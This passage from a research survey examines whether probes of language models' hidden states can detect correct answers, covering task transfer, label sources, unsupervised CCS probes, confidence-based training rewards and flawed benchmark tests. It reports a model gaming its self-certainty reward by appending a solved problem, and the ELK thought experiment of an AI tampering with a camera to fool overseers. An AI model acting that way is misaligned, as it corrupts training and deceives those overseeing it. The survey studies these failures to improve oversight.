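The base rate does not explain the difference between the rows, however. At 8B, the probe rated a random PIT as more likely to be correct than a random near miss 76% of the time. After controlling for length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the model's chances at the start, the probe was still more likely to miss PITs than near misses, by 12.5 points at 8B and 3.7 points at 4B. One possible reason is that a model that has settled on a wrong approach finishes it as smoothly as a right one, as the sceptics' argument about firmly held errors predicts. The researchers did not measure the text classifier's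 misses by type, so a checker that reads only the text may have the same weakness.

The blind spot also depends on how the probe is trained. Another probe used the same hidden states but learned from the rollout values of wrong traces. At 8B, it reversed the order, ranking PITs above near misses only 40% of the time. The two probes also differed in several other training details, so the labels may not fully explain the reversal.

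### Finding the step

Knowing the PIT step would let a system go back to just before it and try again. The researchers compared probes that look for this step with a rule that never reads the hidden states. PIT steps tend to come late, so the rule predicts a fixed fraction $f$ of the way through a trace of $L$ steps:

$$t = \text{round}(f(L-1))$$

With $f = 0.75$ and 21 steps, it always picks step 15. A prediction counted as a hit if it was within two steps of the PIT step.

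For the 4B model, a probe trained directly on PIT steps was right in 46.3% of 2,289 new cases, compared with 46.9% for the length rule. The probe did not beat the rule in any of 10 training runs. Averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 points (interval 0.2 to 5.0) under one training scheme and by a smaller, uncertain margin under the other. For the 8B model, the researchers tested only one kind of probe, trained on rollout values. It was right in 42.9% of cases, compared with 50.3% for the length rule, and did worse than the rule in all five runs.

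The small gain from averaging suggests that the probes pick up something besides length. Two flaws in the data may hide more of this signal. The researchers recorded some positions incorrectly, so in about half of the traces the hidden state meant for the final step came from an earlier step. The PIT steps are also uncertain because they rest on a handful of rollouts at roughly every second step. Repeating the search with rollouts found 80.4% of the PIT steps in a smaller 4B collection, but it used the same estimates that had defined those steps, so that figure is not a fair target for a probe.

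Even a perfect detector of PIT steps would not check validity. A rollout counts as a success if its final answer is right, even if the argument for it is bad. A model can also make an invalid step and later correct it, and such a step is not a PIT step. Zhao and colleagues used computation graphs to try to detect whether each step was correct, which is closer to validity, but their detectors transferred poorly between tasks.

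### Signals that depend on the premises

The best evidence for a signal about reasoning comes from the logic and maze tasks of Villuri and colleagues, which included controls that limited how well probes could classify a conclusion by its wording alone. Probes still did better than chance on both tasks, so the signal they detect depends partly on how a conclusion relates to its premises, at least in short, artificial problems.

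None of these studies demonstrates a general method for reading validity from a model's internal states. Such a method would have to recognise an invalid step in an ordinary solution, whatever the subject and whether or not the final answer is right. A convincing test would change one premise so that a step no longer follows, and compare that with an equally large edit that leaves the step valid. It would keep the final answer and format the same in both versions, and report results separately for flaws that the model itself had accepted.

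## Whether there is one correctness signal or many

A checker that reads hidden states is most useful on tasks without labelled answers. The probe must then be trained on a different task, and it will work only if correctness looks much the same inside the model on both. Earlier methods gave mixed evidence that it does. Trajectory readers also worked on multiple-choice benchmarks left out of their training, but the computation graphs of Zhao and colleagues showed different signs of error in arithmetic and in word problems.

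Some researchers argue that a model has one direction for correctness that many tasks share, while others argue that each kind of task has its own.

### Comparing two directions

The simplest direction is the difference of means, the correct average minus the wrong one. Suppose two correct answers to trivia questions have the hidden states $(3, 2)$ and $(5, 0)$, and two wrong answers have $(0, 1)$ and $(2, 1)$. The averages are $(4, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, so

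$$w_{\text{trivia}} = (4, 1) - (1, 1) = (3, 0)$$

The score of a new answer is $w \cdot h$, which here depends only on the first number. Suppose correct algebra answers average $(2, 5)$ and wrong ones average $(2, 1)$. The algebra direction is $(0, 4)$, which is perpendicular to the trivia direction, so their cosine similarity is 0. The trivia direction gives both algebra averages the same score, 6, so it is useless for algebra, although a probe trained on algebra would do well.

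Training on both tasks can hide this problem. The sum of the two directions, $(3, 4)$, gives the trivia averages scores of 16 (correct) and 7 (wrong), and the algebra averages 26 (correct) and 10 (wrong), so a cut-off of 13 separates the averages on both tasks. One probe can therefore handle two tasks that share no signal. Only a test on a third task, left out of the training, can show whether the probe has found a signal common to the tasks.

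### Evidence for a common direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023, *The Geometry of Truth*) studied simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words in Meta's Llama 2 models. They recorded the hidden state at the end of each statement and plotted these states along the directions in which they varied most. In the 13B and 70B models, true statements separated clearly from false ones, and the directions that separated them aligned "often, but not always" across different sets of statements. In the 13B model, for example, the direction from false to true for statements of the form "x is larger than y" was opposite to the one for "x is smaller than y". In the 70B model, the two directions were the same.

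Their explanation is that another feature can coincide with truth in one dataset but not in another. For example, the names "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, whether they appear in the true statement "Beijing is in China" or the false statement "Beijing is not in China". A probe trained only on affirmative statements may learn to detect this association instead of truth. If the training data also include negated statements, association no longer predicts truth. On this account, varied training data help because they remove such coincidences. The study used statements that the models were very likely to know, so it provides little evidence about checking answers to hard questions.

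Liu and colleagues extended the same idea by training a "universal truthfulness hyperplane" on 41 datasets. They tested it on eight others, from three types of task left out of training: sentence completion, short factual questions and summarisation. It was 14 percentage points more accurate than a probe trained on a single dataset. The variety of the training datasets mattered more than the amount of data, and an average of ten examples per dataset was enough for good results.

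Many of the text-generation datasets contain only correct answers, so GPT-4 Turbo was used to write convincing false ones. A probe could then learn to recognise GPT-4 Turbo's style rather than correctness. Because every dataset built this way shares that style, the probe would work on all of them, which would look like evidence of a universal correctness signal.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, measured how many dimensions the correctness signal takes up in 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They used TruthfulQA and kept only the directions in the hidden states that varied most closely with the labels. Detection was best with 2 to 8 directions and got worse with more. For the smallest GPT-2 model, the AUROC was 0.758 with 3 directions and 0.621 with 32. With only these few directions, a distance rule like CLUE's did about as well as a trained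 probe. For GPT-2, 25 labelled examples gave 90% of the AUROC obtained with all the data.

The drop beyond 8 directions doesn't by itself show that the model uses so few, because a classifier with little data will fit chance patterns in any extra directions. In a further experiment on five of the models, the researchers swapped part of the hidden state between correct and wrong answers to see whether the predicted verdict switched too. The effect was strongest when they swapped one to five dimensions, which is better evidence that the models use only a few.

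A correctness signal can take up few dimensions on each dataset, but those dimensions can differ between datasets. When Cho and colleagues applied the TruthfulQA probes to three other datasets (science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims), the average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. Training on several datasets at once, always leaving out the one used for testing, raised the average from 0.66 to 0.91 for Qwen2-7B and from 0.39 to 0.81 for Mistral 7B, but hardly helped the GPT-2 models.

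These are the best transfer results for a common direction, but they come from tasks where a probe is hardly needed. On the same three datasets, the probability that Qwen2-7B assigned to an answer being true had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 without any labels. The averages also leave out a fifth dataset, HaluEval, because its examples have a different structure. The TruthfulQA probes scored 0.18 to 0.47 there, worse than guessing, although a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. A new task may well have an unfamiliar structure too, so probes trained on other tasks could fail on it in the same way.

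### Evidence for separate directions

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) report several directions in *Correctness Is a Direction*, despite its title. They took 50 multiple-choice questions, subtracted the average hidden state of the wrong options from that of the correct option, and averaged the differences. On ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, picking the option that scored highest along this direction gave Qwen2.5-1.5B an accuracy of 61.1%, up from 41.0% when picking the option the model rated most probable. Subtracting the hidden state of the question without any answer instead gave only 35.1%, since that direction mostly reflects whether some answer is present.

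The table shows how much using the ARC direction on other benchmarks changed accuracy, in percentage points, compared with picking the most probable option.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| MMLU chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| MMLU world history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| HellaSwag (likely sentence endings) | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
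| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA, with its own direction | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

A direction learned from science questions helped with history questions, but it helped far less on TruthfulQA than a direction learned from TruthfulQA itself. The losses on HellaSwag are harder to interpret, because even a direction learned from HellaSwag improved results for only one of the three models.

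Armstrong and colleagues also compared the directions for ARC, MMLU biology and TruthfulQA in five models. Most cosine similarities were below 0.17 and none exceeded 0.31, so they describe the directions as nearly perpendicular.

Noise probably makes these figures too low. For Llama 3.2 1B, the average difference vector was 8.1 times as long as the typical standard deviation of one of its 2,048 components. With 50 examples, chance variation alone would produce a length of about $\sqrt{2048/50} \approx 6.4$ on the same scale. Roughly 60% of the squared length could therefore be noise, in which case two directions computed from separate sets of ARC questions would have a cosine of only about 0.4. A cosine of 0.15 between tasks still suggests different directions, but they may overlap more than that figure implies.

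Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested answers that the models wrote themselves and found the strongest signal at the *exact answer tokens*, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral 7B Instruct, moving the probe from the last token of the response to these tokens raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia questions and from 0.74 to 0.92 on maths. A probe that always reads the last token can miss much of the signal, so if it fails a transfer test, the signal may still be present at other tokens.

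Orgad and colleagues avoided that confusion by choosing the best token and layer for each test dataset. They trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. Most of the AUROCs were above 0.5, partly because the researchers counted a reversed ranking as a success. But the probes' AUROCs were little higher than that of the best score based on output probabilities, except when the training and test tasks needed similar skills, such as recalling facts or using common sense.

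This subtraction measures whether a borrowed probe adds anything to the output, which is what a user of the probe wants to know, but it doesn't settle whether one direction is shared across tasks. If a model had a single direction for confidence, a probe could find it on every task and still do no better than the output probabilities.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) challenge the idea of a common direction most directly, in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They tested three models on seven datasets, again having the models write the answers. Probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but mostly failed to transfer between those and biology or maths. The cosine similarity between probes was below 0.5 for most pairs of datasets and above 0.7 for the best-matched pair.

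"Orthogonal" is a loose description of these results. A cosine of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees, while two random directions in the 3,584-dimensional space used here typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Many of the probes may therefore overlap considerably. Cosines also explained only about a third of the variation in how well probes transferred.

Azizian and colleagues have stronger evidence from training on six datasets and testing on the seventh. Performance dropped substantially whichever dataset was held out. A more complex classifier, which could switch between 16 small networks depending on the input, did no better. They also used labels from the held-out dataset, but only to find the best weighted sum of the other six directions. This sum still did worse than a probe trained on the held-out dataset, so at least part of that dataset's direction is missing from the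 other six.

The researchers also measured how this affects someone who needs a safe cut-off. With the ordinary cut-off, probes accepted an average of 34% of the wrong answers on a new task, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. The researchers then tried conformal prediction, which uses labelled answers to set a cut-off that should keep the share of wrong answers accepted below a chosen limit, here 30%. A version designed for several tasks reduced the average to 9%, but it accepted only 24% of the correct answers.

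### Trivia, sums and word problems

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, give a clearer idea of where the boundary might lie. They computed a difference-of-means direction from TriviaQA questions in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They read the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, and tested whether the same direction predicted success on other datasets:

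| Test questions | AUROC, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 |
| The year a notable person was born | 0.68–0.83 |
| Which country won an Olympic event | 0.59–0.77 |
| Simple sums, such as 5 plus 2 | 0.78–0.86 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 |

The paper describes the failure on GSM8K as a failure in mathematical reasoning, but the direction worked well on sums. The difference may be that a model gets a short sum right in much the same way as it recalls a fact, while its success on a word problem depends on steps it has yet to take. The hidden states did contain some information about word problems, since directions trained on each dataset did reasonably well on that dataset.

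Some of the signal lies outside the question's wording. On the city questions, the direction for Llama 3.1 8B beat a classifier that used a numerical summary of the question's text, by 0.732 to 0.663, but it lost to that classifier on TriviaQA, by 0.804 to 0.852. On sums, the direction also lost to a simpler method, the 70B model's stated confidence, by 0.835 to 0.913.

Transfer also depended on the training data. Directions learned from the narrow datasets were mostly perpendicular to one another and transferred less reliably than the TriviaQA direction, which was learned from questions on many topics. The 70B model had the most consistent direction across datasets, which fits the trend Marks and Tegmark saw. Armstrong and colleagues found no such trend in Llama, where the directions were further apart at 8 billion parameters than at 1 billion.

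### What each study left out of training

To say that a probe "generalises" can mean very different things. All seven studies tested their probes on new items, but they differ in what else was new.

| Study | Training data | New in the test | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | One or two sets of statements | Topics and sentence forms | Supplied |
| Liu and colleagues | 41 datasets | Three types of task | Supplied |
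| Cho and colleagues | One or several datasets | Datasets, and in one test the model | Supplied |
| Armstrong and colleagues | 50 questions from one benchmark | Benchmarks | Supplied |
| Orgad and colleagues | One dataset | Datasets and skills | The model |
| Azizian and colleagues | One or six datasets | Datasets and subjects | The model |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Usually TriviaQA | Datasets and subjects | The model, after the prediction |

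The more promising results on joint training come from supplied answers, and the worst come from answers that models wrote themselves, which are the kind a checker has to judge. Armstrong and colleagues used the ARC direction to choose among five answers that a model had written to each trivia question. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's usual answer and 46.7% for a perfect choice among the five. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the poor result to the change from short, uniform options to sentences of varying length.

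Some of the evidence for separate signals may reflect the design of TruthfulQA more than how language models work. Its wrong answers are popular misconceptions, and both Liu et al. and Cho et al. found that probes trained on it transferred badly. That is a reason not to train on TruthfulQA alone, but it can't explain the failures that Azizian et al. reported, because they did not use it.

Probes are harder to transfer to a new model than to a new task. A probe trained on the smallest GPT-2 had an AUROC of only 0.59 on the next size up, and Cho and colleagues' probes did no better than chance when transferred between GPT-2 and Qwen2. There is no reason to expect two separately trained models to use the same coordinates. Gnosis did much better on sibling models, though perhaps only by reprocessing their text.

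The results favour a signal that many factual questions share, plus components specific to other skills. None of the seven studies combines training as varied as that of Liu and colleagues with answers written by the model under test. A study that did both could settle whether there is one signal or many. Researchers would leave one whole skill, such as multi-step maths, out of a probe's training, and choose the layer, token and cut-off without using any of that skill's labels. They would then test the probe on that skill against a second probe trained on it and against the model's own output scores. If the first probe nearly matched the second and beat the output scores, on one skill after another, there would be a common signal worth using. If only the second probe did well, each skill would need its own labels.

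Changing a model's hidden states could also test whether different tasks share a correctness signal. When Cho and colleagues shifted the hidden states of Qwen2-7B along the direction learned from TruthfulQA, the model's error rate on new TruthfulQA questions fell from 56% to 52%, while random directions had almost no effect. They did not try this on other datasets. If a direction learned from factual questions also reduced errors on word problems, that would be strong evidence that the two tasks share a signal.

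## Whether outside labels can be dispensed with

If each skill needs its own labels, as many of the transfer results suggest, an internal check depends heavily on where those labels come from. Each common source makes its own kind of mistake, which a probe can learn:

| Source | How it labels an answer | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Compares the result with a known one | Rejects a right answer in unexpected notation; accepts bad reasoning with the right result |
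| Program | Runs tests or checks a proof | Misses untested cases; rejects sound proofs for technical reasons |
| People | Read the answer and grade it | Share misconceptions; overlook flaws that are hard to see |
| LLM judge | Reads the answer and grades it | Gets the problem wrong itself; accepts convincing nonsense |
| The model itself | Counts its most frequent answer as right | Endorses mistakes that it makes consistently |

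Random mistakes do less harm than systematic ones. Suppose a labeller flips one label in ten at random. If answers with a certain hidden state are correct with probability $q$, the chance that such an answer carries the label "correct" is

$$0.9q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.1 + 0.8q$$

This is 0.82 for $q = 0.9$ and 0.26 for $q = 0.2$. A probe with enough training data would still rank the answers correctly, but its probabilities would be too close to 0.5.

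Systematic mistakes in the labels change what the probe learns. In Wang's test on company filings, some answers were wrong even though eight further attempts agreed with them. A majority vote would label these answers correct, and a probe trained on the votes would learn to accept others like them. The same risk applies when a larger model labels the steps, as it did for GSM8K in the study of computation graphs, or when the probed model makes its own labels, as ReProbe allows.

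### Learning what people would say

A probe can also fit error-free labels perfectly and still learn the wrong thing. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explained this problem with a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. An AI system runs the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people approve the sequences whose predicted video looks good. Some sequences would tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after a thief has taken it. To predict that video, the system must take the tampering into account, so its internals contain information that the video lacks.

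The owners could train a *reporter*, a reader of those internals that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can only label cases simple enough for people to understand. At least two reporters would fit these labels:

- A *direct translator* converts what the system has worked out about the diamond into an answer.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

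If people label every training case correctly, both reporters have the same training loss. They give different answers only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, which is when the owners most need the truth. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes.

A correctness probe is a simple reporter. If people supply its labels, it might learn to detect whether a person would accept an answer, which a model trained on human text may well represent. Like Levinstein and Herrmann's worry about labels, this problem is smaller for maths and greatest for questions that nobody can check. The labels can't rule out such a human simulator, but training wouldn't necessarily produce one. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find.

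One proposed remedy was to reward reporters whose answers respond more to changes in the system's internals, since a human simulator needs only the actions and the video. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a human simulator could use the internals as a source of random numbers to choose among situations that fit the video. Its answers would vary with the internals without reporting what the system had worked out.

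### Training a probe on consistency

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid labels altogether. They reasoned that truth has a structure few other features share, because a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), has four steps:

1. Turn each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$).
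2. Record the model's hidden state for each text.
3. Subtract the average hidden state of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. This removes most of the difference between the two words.
4. Train a linear probe $p$, which gives each text a probability of being true, to minimise the loss

$$\big(p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big)^2 + \min\big(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\big)^2$$

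averaged over all questions.

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would allow the probe to answer 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises a probe unless it gives one of the texts a probability near zero. If the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the loss is

$$(0.9 - 0.8)^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$$

By comparison, the loss is 0.25 if both probabilities are 0.5, and zero if they are 1 and 0. To answer the question, CCS averages $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$. Here the average is 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

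Burns and colleagues tested CCS, which is trained without labels, on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Its accuracy, averaged over five models, was 71.2%. Using the models' own output scores, with the cut-off set so that half of the answers were positive, gave 67.2%. A probe trained with labels on the same hidden states was 83.7% accurate, 12.5 points better than CCS.

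CCS was also harder to mislead on one model, UnifiedQA. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of the model's output scores fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly from 82.1% to 83.8%. But the researchers found that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the unfamiliar prompt may have caused the drop. This weakens the evidence that the model represents the right answer internally when it gives a false one.

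The results still depended on some outside information. Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9 give the same loss as 0.9 and 0.2, so the loss doesn't distinguish a truth detector from a falsehood detector. The researchers tried both readings on each test set and kept the more accurate one. They say that, in principle, statements joined by "and" could show which reading is correct without labels.

### Other features with the same loss

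The larger difficulty is that many features unrelated to truth also satisfy the CCS loss. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that *any* yes/no feature of the questions does. For example, a probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 when a question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero even though the probe doesn't track whether the answers are true.

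Less extreme probes have the same problem. Swapping 0.9 and 0.2 reverses the answer but leaves the loss at 0.05, and a probe could make that swap on any subset of the questions. Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a slightly corrected loss. The proofs don't show that a linear probe can represent every such feature, or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues argue that, in practice, training finds whichever feature is most prominent in the hidden states.

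They tested this on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. In the simplest experiment, they asked whether film reviews were positive and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, learned to detect the added word perfectly. Two other unsupervised methods also detected the word and did no better than chance at classifying the reviews.

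In a more realistic version, the prompt gave the opinion of a character, Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive." CCS and the other unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers point out that the probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer. They did not expect real datasets to contain such an obvious cue, so they also ran an experiment in which Alice never stated an opinion on the test item. The prompt said only that she always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answers Alice would give on texts about companies, but were mostly right on other topics. The other unsupervised methods still gave mostly correct answers in this experiment.

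Alice is an example of the human-simulator problem. A character's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, so even a stricter consistency test might not tell them apart. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, a 2024 paper on CCS, likewise notes that after the subtraction removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", the most prominent remaining feature is not necessarily knowledge.

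Probes trained with labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, so the hidden states contained the right answer as well as the distracting feature, and training on labels made the probe pick out the answer. Cho and colleagues found with GPT-2 that a few dozen labels can be nearly enough, so avoiding labels saves little work where someone can check that many answers. On questions that nobody can check, there is no way to test which feature an unsupervised probe has found.

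### Scoring a path without training

Chain-of-Embedding doesn't train a probe at all. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, averaged the hidden states of an answer's tokens at each layer, which gives one vector per layer. They treated these vectors as points on a path and measured the distance $M$ and the angle $A$ between each pair of neighbours. The simpler of their two scores is

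$$\text{CoE-R} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\left(\frac{M(h_\ell, h_{\ell+1})}{M(h_0, h_L)} - \frac{A(h_\ell, h_{\ell+1})}{A(h_0, h_L)}\right)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. Dividing by the distance and angle between the first and last vectors makes answers with different starting and end points comparable.

Suppose a two-layer model's vector starts at $(1, 0)$ and ends at $(0, 1)$. If the middle vector is $(1, 1)$, the score is about 0.21. If it is $(2, 2)$, the angles stay the same but the path is longer, and the score rises to about 1.08. A higher score is meant to indicate a correct answer. The second score, CoE-C, treats each distance and angle as the length and direction of an arrow, then takes the length of the average arrow. This makes it less sensitive to extreme values.

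The table gives average AUROCs for seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The last column gives the best average among ten other label-free methods, most of which use output probabilities or repeated answers.

| Domain | CoE-R | CoE-C | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.694 | 0.752 | 0.661 |
| Reasoning | 0.632 | 0.635 | 0.552 |
| Knowledge | 0.637 | 0.639 | 0.561 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.593 |

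This comparison is fairer than those for LiLaVe and CRV because neither side used labelled answers for training. It suggests that hidden states contain some information not found in simple output scores, but outside maths an AUROC of about 0.65 is too low for checking individual answers.

Wang and colleagues did use labels to design the formula. They compared correct and incorrect answers from one model, Qwen2-7B, and found that correct ones tended to have longer paths and smaller angles, so they gave distance a plus sign and angle a minus sign. Those signs don't suit every model. On Qwen1.5-7B's maths answers, CoE-R had an AUROC of 0.384, worse than guessing, while CoE-C reached 0.772. Someone with no labelled answers couldn't have known which score to trust.

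The method also did much worse on individual reasoning steps, scoring close to chance when Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues used it as a baseline for their computation graphs. A difference that shows up across a whole answer may be too faint to detect in a single step, or it may reflect something other than errors, such as the length or difficulty of the problem.

### Using a model's confidence as a reward

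If a model's own signals track correctness, they might also replace labels in training. In the usual form of reinforcement learning for maths, a model writes several answers to each problem, a program rewards those that match the reference answer, and training makes similar answers more likely. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Intuitor, a method that replaces the program's reward with the model's confidence. Intuitor computes confidence from output probabilities rather than hidden states, so it tests label-free signals in general but not probes.

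Its reward, *self-certainty*, measures how far the model's predictions are from giving every token the same probability. For one prediction, it is

$$-\frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log(V p_j)$$

where $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$. With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0, 0.6 and 0.4 give about 0.02, and 0.9 and 0.1 give about 0.51. Intuitor averages this over the whole answer, compares seven answers to the same problem and reinforces those with above-average self-certainty.

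The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 MATH problems with three different rewards. The table shows its accuracy in percent:

| Test | Before training | Reference answers | Majority vote | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.3 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| MATH500 | 54.4 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (writing code) | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| CRUXEval (predicting what code does) | 23.6 | 34.1 | 29.9 | 41.6 |

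Training with self-certainty as the reward came within a few points of training with reference answers in maths and did better on code, which was not part of the training. However, a higher score after training doesn't show that the reward distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.2% on GSM8K before training and 71.1% afterwards. The first score was so low because the model wrote repetitive nonsense when given a chat-style prompt, so much of the gain could come from learning to write a readable answer.

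Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, measured this effect. They trained Qwen2.5-3B in nearly the same way and counted its right answers to 500 MATH problems, with and without the required format:

| Training steps | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

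(The paper's text gives 235 for the last total, but that is the number of wrong answers.) By step 20, the model would have scored 28 more right answers, a gain of 5.6 percentage points, on a test that requires the right format, but it was solving no more problems than before, and by step 40 it was solving fewer.

Other base models showed a similar rise and fall, and some ended below their starting accuracy. Models already tuned to follow instructions gained little. An exception was Qwen2.5-Math, which had extensive training in maths and kept improving. As training went on, the models used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce a recheck of an earlier step. *No Free Lunch* argues that the training first reduced the models' excessive hesitation and then made them overconfident.

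Once a signal becomes a training target, it can stop tracking correctness, because training favours anything that raises the signal. In the Intuitor experiments, when a fixed copy of the original model computed self-certainty, the model being trained learned after about 100 steps to add an extra, already solved problem to its answers. This raised its reward while its accuracy collapsed. Computing self-certainty with the current version of the model prevented this in those experiments, but it didn't prevent the decline reported in *No Free Lunch*.

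*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) attributes the rise and fall to *sharpening*. Rewards based on confidence or agreement make a model give its preferred answers more often, whether or not they are right. Suppose a model gives the right answer to one problem 60% of the time, and to another 30% of the time because it prefers a particular wrong answer. Full sharpening moves these figures to 100% and 0%. Average accuracy rises from 45% to 50%, but the model can no longer solve the second problem. In the paper's experiments, accuracy rose and then fell with every reward of this kind, and the choice of reward affected only how soon the fall began.

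Sharpening a model's answers to one problem can also damage its answers to others, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, a paper from October 2026, cites a finding that training was stable on 128 problems or fewer but went wrong on 512 or more. In the worst cases, a model gives the same answer to every problem. All its attempts at each problem then agree, so a majority vote gives it the highest possible reward.

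He and colleagues also found that training on small datasets could improve reasoning even when the majority answers were wrong. If rewarding wrong answers can help, improved accuracy is poor evidence that the reward measures correctness. The same caution applies to *SARL* (2026), which rewards how a model organises its reasoning, regardless of its answer. It reports that this matches or beats training on reference answers in maths. That would make it a useful training method, but it wouldn't show that well-organised reasoning reliably indicates a correct answer.

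*Right Makes Might* (2026) builds a reward from hidden states. It compares several attempts at a problem and rewards the correct ones for having similar hidden states at a chosen position. An outside check must first identify which attempts are correct.

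## How internal scores compare with tests, proofs and judges

Outside checks supply most of the labels used to train probes, but these checks are sometimes wrong too. The table compares three of them with an internal score.

| Check | What a pass establishes | Main cost | Access needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal score | The hidden states resemble those of answers labelled correct | Collecting labels; scoring is then cheap | The model's hidden states | Accepts confident errors; loses accuracy on new tasks |
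| Test run | The program behaved as expected on the inputs tried | Writing good tests and running the code | Code that runs, and expected results | Misses untested cases; rejects valid solutions |
| Proof checker | A formal statement follows from formal assumptions | Writing the statement and the proof | A formal version of the claim | The statement doesn't match what the user meant |
| LLM judge | A model's verdict on the text was favourable | At least one run of a language model | The text alone | Changes its verdict for irrelevant reasons; misses convincing errors |

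### What a passing test shows

A test run shows how a program behaves on the inputs tried. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) describes the task of adding up the odd numbers at even positions in a list, counting from 0. A language model wrote a program that used the odd positions instead. For the list [5, 8, 7, 1], the right total is 12, but the faulty program returns 1. It returns the right totals for [3, 3] and [2, 4], so it would pass a test suite containing only those two lists.

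Tests can also reject programs that work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems taken from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the project's code, and its changes must pass tests that it never sees. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in at least 59.4% of them:

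- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests demanded details of the implementation that a correct solution doesn't need. One suite imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions, so a program that solves the problem under another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covers a single bug in a function, while the tests also cover two others.
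- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3, where flawed tests are likely to be more common. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and engineers in a separate review judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all the tasks are broken. Many of the tests are again too strict, but some are too lenient and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers identified excessive leniency as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

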